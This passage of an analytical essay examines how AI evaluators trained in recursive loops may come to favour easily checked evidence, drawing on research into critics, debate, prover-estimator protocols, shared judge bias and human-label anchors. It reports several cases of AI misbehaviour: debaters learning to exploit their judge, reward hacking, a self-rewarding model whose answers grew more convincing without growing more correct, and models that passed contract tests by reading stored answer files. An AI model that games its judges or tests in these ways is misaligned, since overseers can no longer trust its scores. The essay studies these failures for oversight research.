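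The same rule suggests how amplification could create measurability bias. A model will probably become reliable at counting deliverables many rounds before it becomes reliable at judging importance, if it ever does. During those rounds, splitting improves verdicts on the measurable parts but worsens the rest. The J-Zero figures average over all kinds of task, so they don't show whether this happened.

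Two of the published splits did leave out a part of the task that needed judgement. One task asked for a marketing plan for a three-month-old coffee shop that would open a second branch after six months. The Challenger's five subtasks covered the shop's selling point, its customers, prices, social media and local partners. None mentioned the second branch, which is probably the riskiest decision in the plan. Another task asked for a sketch of a mysterious aristocrat. The subtasks covered his looks, age and rank, personality, backstory and the tone of the writing, but none dealt with how to make him mysterious. The models that answered the subtasks and combined the answers could still see the original request, so they may have repaired these gaps. Chu and colleagues told the Challenger to avoid vague steps, much as the reviewers of rubrics were told to remove ambiguity.

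### A judge that came to rely less on style

The Judge improved despite the bad labels at the start. Its average accuracy on RM-Bench, a separate test for reward models, rose from 92.6 to 94.0 per cent. The test has three levels of difficulty. The better answer has the more elaborate style in easy pairs and the plainer style in hard pairs. Accuracy rose from 85.1 to 89.9 per cent on the hard pairs and fell from 97.4 to 96.7 per cent on the easy ones.

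The gap between the two levels therefore shrank from 12.3 points to 6.8. This gap roughly measures how much style sways the Judge. Accuracy on the middle level didn't change, so the Judge seems to have learned to discount style without getting better at recognising quality. This is one of the clearer cases of a loop correcting a bias without new human labels. However, elaborate style is only a stand-in for legible evidence, since a plainly written answer can be full of figures.

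It's less clear that decomposition caused the shift away from style. When Chu and colleagues ran the loop without the amplification pairs, the models' overall benchmark score fell from 37.6 to 36.0. It fell to 36.6 without the other kind of pair, and to 34.5 with a Judge that never changed. So the amplification pairs helped on balance, despite their early errors. But these scores measure the Solver, and the researchers don't report RM-Bench results for the Judges from the reduced runs, so the shift could have come from either kind of pair.

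The timing is consistent with amplification playing a role. The run with a fixed Judge kept pace with the full method for the first three rounds, then levelled off just as the divided answers began to win more than half of their comparisons. Chu and colleagues attribute the gap to the fixed Judge, which they say could no longer distinguish the Solver's good answers from its bad ones. Both explanations may be right.

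The gains themselves also call for caution. The Judge began as an existing reward model already trained on preference data, so the loop started from a fairly good standard. Other language models scored the open-ended benchmarks, and any bias they shared with the Judge would have looked like progress. With a small Llama model as Challenger and Solver, the score on open-ended tasks rose only from 17.0 to 17.3.

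The reduced runs would offer an easy way to test the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano, at least for this one bias. A researcher could give the same matched proposals to the final Judge from the full method and the final Judge from the run without amplification pairs. If the Judge trained on divided answers picked the milestones less often, splitting would have helped to correct the bias. If it picked them more often, training on divided answers would have led it to favor the parts that divide well.

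## Critics, debates and second judges

Copies of one model may all miss the same consideration when they split up a question. Developers can instead add participants who criticize a verdict or reach their own separately. A critic reads the proposals and the evaluator's reasoning, and lists the flaws it finds. In a debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge. On a panel, several judges score the work separately and the developer combines their scores.

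A critic, a debate or a second judge could show that an evaluator had overrated the forty milestones. A critic could point out that the team might meet all forty and still learn nothing new. In a debate, the model arguing for the second proposal could ask who would use the promised datasets, and its opponent would have to answer. On a panel, one judge might score the second proposal much higher than the other judges did, which would give the funder a reason to reread both proposals.

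Critics, debates and second judges can reduce the bias only if some participant notices the neglected consideration and the judge is able to give it weight. If a critic noticed the problem in half of the affected pairs, and the judge gave those objections proper weight 40 per cent of the time, only a fifth of the skewed verdicts would change. A six-point bias would fall to about five.

### What a critic learns from its judge

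Developers often train critics to raise objections that the judge accepts. Suppose a critic can raise one of two sound objections to the proposal with milestones. One is that milestone 17 promises a dataset that another group released last year. The judge can confirm this with a search, and accepts it 90 per cent of the time. The other is that nobody outside the team would do anything differently if the team met all forty milestones. Assessing this takes judgement, and the judge accepts it only 30 per cent of the time.

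If each accepted objection earns one point, the earlier update rule with η = 1 multiplies the odds of choosing the dataset objection by about 1.8 each round. A critic that starts by raising the two objections equally often will raise the dataset objection 95 per cent of the time after five rounds. The critic may still be able to recognise the larger problem, but training has made it unlikely to mention that problem. A funder who read only its critiques would conclude that the proposal's main fault was a duplicated dataset.

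This wouldn't always help the proposal with milestones. A critic can check each of forty dated promises, but very little in an argument about the next ten years. A judge that counted confirmed flaws could therefore turn against the milestones and favour proposals that commit to nothing, which would fit the finding that evaluators often prefer vague answers. The judge would still be giving too much weight to evidence that is easy to check, but that evidence would now be of flaws instead of merits. A developer who adds a critic should rerun the matched pairs, because the critic could reverse the bias without improving the verdicts.

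Rewarding critics for moving the judge toward the correct verdict would avoid this problem, but someone has to know which verdict is correct. If the same model supplies the answer, the check may only confirm that model's own standard, as happened when model-written test reports agreed with a faulty rubric.

### Can a critic see what everyone else missed?

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), Wen, Lou and colleagues tested whether criticism gets easier when critics can build on earlier criticism. They gave 32 graduates multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams. Participants answered some questions directly. On others, they read two people's answers and reasoning, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. At the next level, they also read two such critiques before answering.

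On school mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 66.3 per cent for direct answers to 82.5 for critiques, 90.6 for critiques of critiques and 93.8 at a further level. A majority vote among five direct answers, which took about as much effort as a critique of critiques, was right 81.8 per cent of the time. The critique structure therefore added about nine points to the accuracy of critiques of critiques, and the rest of their gain over direct answers came from having more people work on each question. On civil service questions, the advantage over the vote was only about two points, or one or two questions out of 64.

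Critiquing also helped people judge a model that was better than they were. On harder mathematics questions, participants working alone were right 43.8 per cent of the time, and the model Qwen2.5-72B was right 63.3 per cent of the time. Participants who reviewed the model's answers reached 68.8 per cent.

AI critics did much worse. Wen and colleagues sorted the results for two small models by whether the answers the models reviewed were right. When both answers were wrong, Gemma 2 9B found the right answer 13.6 per cent of the time and Qwen2.5 14B 1.1 per cent. Critiques of critiques didn't help; the rates were 4.8 and 1.6 per cent. When only one answer was right, the critics were right 42.3 and 55.5 per cent of the time.

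The case with two wrong answers matters most for a shared bias, because if two assessments both treat the milestones as decisive, the critic has to raise something that neither mentions. However, newer models may do much better than these two models, and questions that a model gets wrong twice are probably hard for it anyway. The questions also had fixed answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether a critic would notice a neglected argument about importance.

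### Debate before a judge with prior beliefs

A debater has a stronger incentive than an ordinary reviewer to find what the other side left out. The judge's existing beliefs partly determine whether that changes the verdict. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, both before and after hearing from AI advisers. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides over three rounds, with sources, and the judge could question them. In others, one copy argued for a randomly chosen side.

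Judges took part in 448 debate sessions and 448 sessions with a single adviser. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while with the single adviser it fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. Judges with mainstream views ended up 15.2 percentage points more accurate with debate than with the single adviser. For sceptical judges the difference was 4.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

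Much of the benefit came from keeping judges from abandoning correct beliefs. Judges with mainstream views gave up a correct answer in 8.6 per cent of debate sessions, compared with 22.9 per cent of sessions with one adviser. Debate corrected 33.3 per cent of judges who began confident but wrong, while the single adviser corrected 41.9 per cent, again a difference that could be chance. A biased evaluator most resembles these confident but wrong judges, so the overall gain probably overstates how much debate would reduce its bias.

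The single adviser was also easy to beat, because it argued for the wrong answer half the time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) used a harder comparison in *Confirmation Bias*. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually right, and spent about twenty minutes researching each question online. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to check.

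The suggestions didn't improve accuracy. Participants who received them were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for those who didn't and 75 per cent for GPT-4 alone. Both groups grew more confident in GPT-4's answer as they researched, even when it was wrong. One participant found nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and took this as a sign that it was correct. Experts thought that only 39 per cent of GPT-4's suggestions for the questions it had got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

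An evaluator that has already picked the milestones could make the same mistake. It might confirm that each deliverable has a date and become more confident, without checking whether the deliverables matter. Asking it for a list of checks wouldn't help much if it based the list on the same criteria.

In a preliminary experiment with 192 people by Recchia and colleagues, participants who saw one argument for each answer were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for those who didn't. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time, so people who saw both arguments still didn't do better than someone who simply accepted its answer. Recchia and colleagues didn't test a debate with several turns.

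Other results with AI judges are mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit in fields where answers can be verified. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that a stronger model exploited a fixed, weaker judge's mistakes less after training on debates scored by that judge. But *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) finds that debate helps human judges but not weaker AI judges. It also cites an experiment in which training through debate improved mathematical reasoning but taught the debaters to exploit their judge.

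None of these experiments measured a preference for legible evidence. A debater can cite a journal article about masks, but can't yet cite one showing which research questions will matter in ten years.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate usually relies on the honest side being able to say where the other side went wrong. An obfuscated argument has a flaw somewhere, but no single step that anyone can identify as wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example credited to Barnes. If a very large number is the product of two unknown primes, a quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them would take far too long.

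Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a composite number is prime. It divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which. If it challenges an interval, its opponent divides that interval again, and the search gets no easier. The judge sees a detailed argument and no specific objection to it. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, this kind of argument also arose naturally in earlier debate experiments.

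Something similar could happen with the milestones. The team might argue in twenty plausible steps that its deliverables will lead to a tool that hospitals use. An experienced reviewer knows that most such tools go unused, but can't say which step will fail. A judge that accepts only specific, checkable rebuttals would dismiss the reviewer's doubt, although it is good evidence.

Prover-estimator debate lets one side express the doubt as a probability. It works as follows:

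1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives its own probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the possible combinations of true and false subclaims.
4. If these probabilities imply a different answer to the original question from the estimator's first estimate, the prover gains reward for having predicted the direction of the change, or loses reward for having got it wrong.
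5. The prover picks a subclaim and the process repeats, with larger rewards at each level. At the last level, a person judges the claim directly.

Suppose the prover offers five subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each subclaim an 80 per cent chance of being true, but no chance that all five are true. The prover then picks one and bets that 80 per cent is too low. In a simple version where a person judges that subclaim immediately, the prover gains 0.2 four times in five and loses 0.8 the other time, so it gains nothing on average. The estimator can therefore reject the argument without knowing which subclaim is false.

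### What the protocol proves and what it assumes

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. If an honest prover's argument meets two conditions, the prover can earn at least a certain positive reward on average, whatever the estimator does. Against any prover, some estimator can keep the average reward to about that minimum multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly, even if the argument meets neither condition. The estimator needs more computation than the prover, and the amount grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each step, so that number has to stay small.

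Together, these results mean that training should favour correct answers if it reaches the right equilibrium and the conditions almost always hold. The conditions are:

- **Provability.** The prover can answer every subclaim that might come up.
- **Stability.** Small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance, where ρ is a modest number.

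For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. Here ρ is 4, so if each supporting study has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 20 per cent chance of being wrong.

The stability condition could itself favour measurable evidence. Suppose the case for the milestones holds if any three of five work packages succeed, while the case for long-term importance needs all five of its steps to be true. If all the parts are true, ρ is about 1.7 for the milestones and 5 for importance. The guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the prover splits a claim. With two splits of the same kind, the guaranteed reward is about 0.22 for the milestones and 0.008 for importance. The estimator would need roughly 700 times as much computation to enforce the smaller guarantee, because the computation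 needed grows with the square of the precision required.

Provability is an even harder condition for the second proposal to meet, because no prover can yet answer every subclaim about the next ten years, so the protocol may reject a correct argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this for the sake of safety, since the protocol can't distinguish correct arguments that fail the stability condition from incorrect ones. The funder could therefore pass over a good speculative project for one whose merits are easier to divide into checkable parts.

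The proof also treats the human judgement at the last level as correct, so if people overweight numbers, the protocol will find the answer that follows from that judgement. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem's definition of stability. The results are theoretical, so they don't show whether ordinary training would find the strategies the proof describes.

### Why more judges don't remove a shared bias

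A panel doesn't need anyone to win an argument, but its members may share the same bias. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, describe this for a development judge, which guides the loop, and a separate auditor, which tests the result. Each one's error has a systematic part and a random part:

development judge's error = b + noise

auditor's error = λb + other noise

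Here b is the development judge's bias and λ is the share of it that the auditor also has. If λ is 0, the auditor's errors are unrelated to that bias, and if λ is 1, the auditor has all of it, as it would if the developer used the same judge in the same way for the audit.

Suppose the development judge overrates proposals with milestones by 10 points on a 100-point scale. The funder audits it with a panel on which every judge has a λ of 0.8, and each score has independent random error with a standard deviation of 15 points. Averaging has these effects:

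| Judges on the panel | Bias of the average | Random error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 points | 15 points |
| 25 | 8 points | 3 points |
| 100 | 8 points | 1.5 points |

A larger panel gives a more precise score, but the score is still 8 points too high. A funder who took close agreement among the judges as a sign of accuracy would become more confident in the wrong result. Adding more judges of the original kind would not reduce the bias, but replacing half the panel with judges whose λ was 0 would reduce it to 4 points.

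If a successor learned the original panel's average scores exactly, its bias would fall from 10 points to 8. Using the same panel in the next round would leave the bias at 8. Lowering it further would require a less biased panel, so a λ of 0.8 doesn't mean the bias falls by a fifth every round.

A shared bias can also make a loop's improvement look larger than it is. Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove that, if the rest of the auditor's error averages zero, the audited improvement differs from the true one by λ times the change in b, the development judge's bias. A bias that affects the first and last systems equally therefore cancels out. But suppose the loop learns to write proposals with more milestones, and the development judge's overrating of those proposals rises from 3 points to 13. If the proposals' true quality improved by 2 points, an auditor that shares 80% of the judge's bias (λ = 0.8)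 would report an improvement of 10 points.

Accumulation can cause this even if the development judge doesn't change. Suppose each accepted change raises the overrating by at least half a point. After twenty accepted changes, the same auditor would overstate the improvement by at least 8 points.

### Different judges can accept the same wrong answers

Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite evidence that judges from different model families can share errors. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B on school mathematics problems in a self-rewarding loop. The model answered in a format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low, and judged its own answers without seeing the known solutions. Zhou kept those solutions out of the loop and compared the final answers with them.

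After two rounds, the model accepted 94 per cent of its answers, up from 72 per cent, but its accuracy stayed at about 20 per cent. Zhou asked other judges to score the answers without training them. In one run, they also accepted more wrong answers after the loop than before it:

| Judge | Before training | After training | Rise compared with the model's own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model's own judge | 65% | 91% | 1.00 |
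| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 0.77 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% | 0.35 |

The last column divides each judge's rise by the rise for the model's own judge. This gives a rough idea of λ, though Zhou didn't calculate it. Gemma's figure may be too low because Gemma already accepted most wrong answers. Judges from other families shared less of the growing error than judges from the same family, but they all shared some of it.

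A panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, accepted 44 per cent of the wrong answers before training and 55 per cent afterwards in this run. Over three runs, the average rose from 44 to 65 per cent. The judges' errors were only moderately correlated. After training, they unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, while independent errors at the same rates would have produced about 497. The judges' individual error rates therefore explain most of the unanimous mistakes, and the correlation explains the other 84 or so.

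Using the panel's verdict as the training reward made matters worse, because it rewarded the model for convincing more judges, not for being correct. The panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41 to 73 per cent, and that of a larger Qwen judge outside the panel rose from 56 to 85 per cent.

Requiring the judge to write its own answer before comparing it with the model's cut the share of wrong answers it accepted to 1.2 per cent. Telling it to recompute the answer, without having to commit to one first, left the rate at 71.9 per cent. Writing an answer first worked because the judge could solve about 93 per cent of these problems itself. In a separate coding test, the same requirement made the weakest judge worse, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong.

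A funder could try something similar by having an evaluator write down what would matter most in a field before it reads the proposals. A long list of milestones might then sway it less. But the evaluator might write down a preference for milestones, and there would be no exact answer to check that against. Zhou leaves open-ended work to future research.

The effect also depends on how often the model is wrong, because the gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers. On a related set of problems with full reasoning, where accuracy began at about 84 per cent, the gap was only about 9 points. The wrong answers that passed after training were shorter on average and neatly structured, with mistakes in the arithmetic. So this is evidence that judges share a weakness for plausible answers, but it doesn't show a shared preference for legible evidence.

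### When the judge changes too

Scores are even harder to interpret if the loop revises its judge. Suppose the judge gives the average proposal 60 points in round one, and a revised judge gives the average proposal 75 in round four. The proposals may have improved, or the new judge may give more points to proposals with milestones. Chen, Zhu and Zheng warn that scores from different rounds are no longer on the same scale when the judge changes, so scores could rise entirely because the standard changed.

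One survey examined 90 studies of systems described as improving themselves recursively. In 14 of them, the system changed its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and 8 of those 14 studies reported no fixed outside reference for the changes. The counts are approximate because an AI assistant did much of the coding of the studies.

One system in the survey, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, does test each new evaluator against a fixed reference. This makes the evaluators comparable with one another, but it doesn't make their scores independent of the system, because the panel that scores its mathematical proofs includes an evaluator that evolved with it. Without that evaluator, the evolved prover no longer came out ahead, scoring 4.03 compared with 4.08 for a human-designed version.

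Rescoring every round's proposals with one unchanged judge would restore a common scale, but any bias the judge shared with the loop would still distort the comparison. Estimating λ requires a reference whose errors are unrelated to that bias, such as a program that tests the claimed property or a fixed set of expert labels.

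## Evidence from outside the loop

An anchor is evidence from outside the loop that developers use to train or test an evaluator. The funder has three kinds to choose from. It can pay reviewers to judge new pairs of proposals, or wait and record what funded projects achieve. It can also run deterministic tests, programs that always return the same answer for the same input, such as a check that a budget adds up.

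Reviewers can weigh anything in a proposal, including its long-term importance, but they cost money and may have biases of their own. Outcomes don't depend on a reviewer's taste, but they arrive late and partly reflect luck. The funder sees outcomes only for the projects it pays for, so an evaluator that turns down most speculative proposals will rarely get evidence that it was wrong about them. Deterministic tests cost almost nothing to repeat, and arguments can't change their results, but someone has to know in advance what to test for.

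### How fresh human labels limit drift

Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, calculated how far a bias can grow when models supply some of their successors' training labels. Their loop starts from a set of human-labelled examples. In each round, people label m new examples and the current model labels another k, and the next model trains on everything collected so far. Suppose that training makes a model at most δ more biased than its data. Then the model's bias can exceed the bias in the human labels by at most:

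δ(m + k)/m

With 1,000 human labels and 9,000 model labels per round, the bound is 10δ. If δ is half a percentage point, the loop can add at most five points of bias, or at most one point if the numbers of human and model labels are equal. The formula gives no limit when there are no human labels.

The same result follows from the formula b(t+1) = a·b(t) + s. In the long run, a tenth of the data comes from people and contains none of the added bias. Each model therefore inherits nine-tenths of the existing excess, and training adds at most δ. So a is 0.9, s is at most δ, and the limit s/(1 − a) is at most 10δ.

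The bias approaches this limit slowly because the old examples stay in the dataset. If the loop starts with 10,000 human labels and every training run adds the full δ in the same direction, the excess is about 2.7δ after ten rounds and 4.1δ after a hundred.

For the bound to hold, the same δ must apply to any labels the loop might produce, and δ must not rise as the dataset grows. People must keep labelling in the same way, and the numbers of human and model labels must stay constant. The examples must also come from the same source every round, and they would not if applicants learned what the evaluator scored highly and wrote longer lists of milestones.

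The bound covers only the bias that the loop adds. If the reviewers overrate milestones by six points and the loop can add at most five, the evaluator's bias could reach eleven. A larger share of human labels would keep the bias closer to six points but wouldn't bring it to zero.

### When the bound held and when it didn't

The size of δ depends partly on how a model handles uncertain cases. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photographs of women who could be doctors or nurses, two-thirds of them labeled "nurse". A model that always gives the likelier label calls them all nurses, which adds 33 points of bias at once, while a model that calls a random two-thirds of them nurses adds none. Developers face the same choice when they record an evaluator's verdicts. In the earlier example, keeping the majority of five verdicts raised a six-point bias to eleven points, and always recording the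 likelier verdict could raise it to fifty.

Taori and Hashimoto tested the bound on image labels and text. In the first experiment, half of the images showed dogs. After about 90 rounds, the share that the model labelled as dogs had risen by 0.8 percentage points when people supplied a fifth of the new labels, and by 0.3 percentage points when they supplied half. Both results were within the bound. The models' overall accuracy improved as the dataset grew.

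The second experiment used photographs of everyday activities. In the categories where women were the majority, 70 per cent of the people were women, but the first model labelled 90 per cent as women. This gap put δ at about 20 points, which made the long-run limit higher than 100 per cent, so it offered no protection. After 16 rounds, the share labelled as women had reached 97 per cent when humans supplied a fifth of the new labels, and 95 per cent when they supplied half. Fresh human labels did little here because each training run added so much bias.

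In the third experiment, a small language model completed sentences, and Taori and Hashimoto counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. When the model searched for the most probable completion, the average count rose from 2.5 to 5.7, more than the theory allowed for that number of rounds. They had estimated δ from the first model alone, which can understate the bias that later training adds. When the model sampled words at random from the more likely options, the count rose only from 0.4 to 0.6, which was within the bound. None of the experiments trained an evaluator, but they suggest that developers should measure δ again in later rounds.

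### Anchors are scarcest where the evidence is hardest to check

The funder can get anchors more easily for some things it cares about than for others. Suppose an evaluator scores delivery and importance separately, and each round adds 10,000 training scores for each. The funder can take half of the delivery scores from project records, but it can afford only 100 expert judgements of importance. If the bound applies to each set of scores, the limit is 2δ for delivery and 100δ for importance. If δ is half a point, those limits are one point and fifty points. The importance scores could drift in any direction, but they will probably drift toward legible evidence if the models' shared prior favours it.

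Waiting for outcomes doesn't solve this. If a round takes a month, the loop will have run 120 times before the first ten-year result arrives. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), points out that training on such distant results is slow and that there may be few of them.

A funder might use forecasting questions instead, but it would have to choose ones that resolve before the next round, such as "Will the team release its dataset by March?" rather than "Will other groups still be working on this problem in ten years?" An evaluator trained on these short-term questions could become very good at predicting which teams meet their deadlines. Its forecasting score would rise even if it learned nothing about importance, or learned to treat punctuality as a sign of importance.

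Old applications are a partial remedy, since the funder already knows what happened to the projects it supported ten years ago, but a current model's training data may include those results. Carlsmith suggests testing models on events after their training data ends, or training separate models only on data from before an earlier date. The second option would allow a ten-year test, but he notes that it is much more expensive.

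Human reviewers can judge importance without waiting, but they may also prefer legible evidence. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that some research tasks have no clear criteria and that people's judgement of them is systematically flawed. If people approve an AI's work on such tasks and developers train on their approval, the remaining errors will tend to be ones people don't notice. In the hotel experiment, participants chose the option that was stronger on the numeric attribute 59 per cent of the time. If the funder's reviewers favoured milestones that often on matched pairs, training on their new labels would raise an evaluator's bias from six points toward nine.

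### What a small sample can do

An anchor can be useful even if it is too small to train on. In the rubric experiment, 36 labels repaired most of the damage in a faulty draft, and RECURSE used 100 human-checked prompts to decide when to stop training. A few dozen labels would hardly matter among thousands of training examples, but they can help a developer choose between two versions of an evaluator.

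Each year the funder could pick some pairs of proposals at random, fund both proposals in each pair, and ask its experts several years later which project contributed more. The experts would judge each project as a whole, so they could give credit for a result that no milestone had mentioned. The funder would have to support some proposals that the evaluator had rejected, because otherwise the experts would have nothing to compare.

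With 100 matched pairs, such an audit would have a standard error of about five points, so a twenty-point bias would stand out but a six-point one could easily be due to chance. Four years of audits at 100 pairs a year would halve the error if the funder tested the same evaluator on all the pairs.

The sample also loses its value as an audit once developers tune the evaluator to it. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes an LLM judge of code quality that his team tuned on 15 code directories scored by senior engineers. The judge matched 80 per cent of the reference scores on those directories but only 51.9 per cent on the full set of 54. The reference scores for the other 39 came from a model calibrated to the engineers, so the comparison isn't purely with human judgement, but the drop is large.

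### Checks that overrule the judge

Wahi mainly proposes letting deterministic checks overrule LLM judges. His team ran loops in which one model rewrote another's instructions for reviewing contracts, legal compliance or code, and the loop kept the versions that scored best. The judges were often lenient. One judge gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness because the code was tidy and conventionally named, while a human expert gave it 1. The program would run out of memory under heavy use. The team rewrote the code judge's rubric four times, several times to make it stricter, but the judge's agreement with the reference scores didn't improve.

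In the system Wahi now uses, a program checks each proposed rewrite before an LLM judge sees it. The program rejects rewrites that make too many edits, tell the model to read files or break the required output format, and the judge can't reverse these rejections. The system applies any rewrite that passes both the program and the judge, reruns the tests and undoes the change if the pass rate falls. Over about fifty iterations, the automatic checks stopped 13 changes. In six of these cases, the judge had approved a rewrite that then lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent.

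Another check uses a test that no system can pass honestly. One contract case wrongly required the reviewing model to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. Models that passed all 47 cases, including this one, turned out to be reading stored answers. The pass rate without access to the answer files was 68.1 per cent. Wahi now plants such cases and treats a perfect score as a reason to investigate.

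But a deterministic check can also give too much weight to what it measures. One of Wahi's programs compared the passage a model quoted from a contract with the passage a human reviewer had marked. It divided the number of different words that appeared in both passages by the number that appeared in at least one, and the model needed a score of at least 0.5 to pass. If the reviewer marked 40 different words and the model quoted only the 15 that mattered, the model scored 0.375 and failed, even though human readers considered such answers correct.

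An LLM judge made a similar mistake on a clause that contained both an illegal 36-month term and a stray semicolon. The reviewing model reported the term, and the judge failed the model for not reporting the semicolon. This looks very much like measurability bias. Wahi writes that mechanical rules are "only as good as their enumeration", and he lists this kind of failure among those he has no deterministic remedy for.

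The danger for the funder is that a program can reject a proposal for lacking dates but not for asking a trivial question. Suppose a date check rejected 12 per cent of the speculative proposals and none of those with milestones. Even with an unbiased judge, the system would pick the proposal with milestones in 56 per cent of matched pairs, so the check alone would have created the six-point bias. The funder could avoid this by limiting automatic rejections to faults that no other merit can excuse, such as a budget that doesn't add up.

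Outside evidence can also be wrong. A data-processing error in one of Wahi's loops reversed some of the human labels, so the loop treated correct warnings about missing tax clauses as mistakes. It then deleted the tax rules from the model's instructions. Outside evidence moves an evaluator toward the recorded answer even when that answer is wrong, so someone needs to check the records too.

Wahi's account is a field report from one company's systems, which other researchers can't rerun. All the models came from one family, most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases, and the pass rates come from single runs.

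### The same model with and without a benchmark

Two studies from 2026 gave the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, research tasks with very different anchors. The first, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), covered ten known faults of language models, such as deception and sycophancy, that public benchmarks already measured. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each on a small model for about half an hour, saw its scores and tried again.

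Each fault had three to five benchmarks. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores. If a method closed 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average would be 53 per cent but the geometric mean would be zero. Using the geometric mean stops agents from neglecting one benchmark to do well on the others, but it can't protect a quality that no benchmark measures.

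For all ten faults, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The improvements mostly held up in open-ended conversations with an auditing model, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Training against a single benchmark didn't generalise this way, so even a measurable fault may need several measures. The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 human researchers, but the agents had an advantage because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and each winning method was the best of roughly 150.

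One trial was close to this loop because a current model helped train a slightly more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. That version then scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten faults, while the released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72 per cent. But Sonnet was optimising for the audit itself, so the early version's score isn't independent evidence that the model had improved.

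The second study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), used expert judgement of whole papers. An agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to work on the central question from each of two unpublished conference submissions. The researchers who wrote those submissions reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but had relied mostly on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. One had also concluded from a few failed attempts that the kind of solution it was looking for did not exist.

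While working, the agents consulted AI reviewers, which found many of the flaws that the experts later raised. The reviewers listed the most damaging flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although the papers needed better experiments. Measurability bias is also an error of weighting, but Kirgis and colleagues didn't test whether the minor complaints were easier to check. Because both papers were poor, the results also don't show whether the AI reviewers could recognise quality or would have rejected any paper.

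The contrast between the studies fits the worry that AI will advance fastest where results are easy to measure. The first study also provided much more evidence, with 1,601 proposed methods compared with two papers in the second, where each expert review took days. But the tasks differed in other ways. The agents in the first study only had to improve on an untrained model and could make many attempts, while those in the second had to meet the standard of a leading conference with one paper each. The expert reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own approaches to the same questions. Asking experts to review the winning methods from Chen and colleagues as research papers would help show how much of the contrast came from how the work was evaluated.

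### Judging research that has no clear test

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In what he calls "number go up" work, the main question is whether a score improved. Normal science involves vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was worth doing or how to interpret its result, but further experiments and mathematics help settle them. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy and long-range forecasting, people have to rely mainly on thinking and arguing. An answer may exist, but it isn't available when they need to judge the work.

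Alignment research includes all three kinds of work. Reducing a sycophancy score is number-go-up work, testing why a model deceives people is normal science, and deciding whether an overall plan for safe AI makes sense is mostly conceptual. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly weak record of evaluating conceptual work, because experts in conceptual fields often keep disagreeing. For the funder, checking milestones is close to number-go-up work, and judging which questions will matter in ten years is conceptual.

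Carlsmith also separates evaluating work from evaluating the process that produced it. If the funder can't check an evaluator's verdict on importance, it can still study how the evaluator behaves on questions with known answers. He suggests training a model on easy problems, testing it on harder ones that people can still check, and using the result to predict how it will do on problems they can't. The funder could compare an evaluator's verdicts with results after one, three and five years. If the evaluator's preference for milestones predicted success after one year but not after five, the funder would have good reason to give that preference less weight when judging work over ten years.

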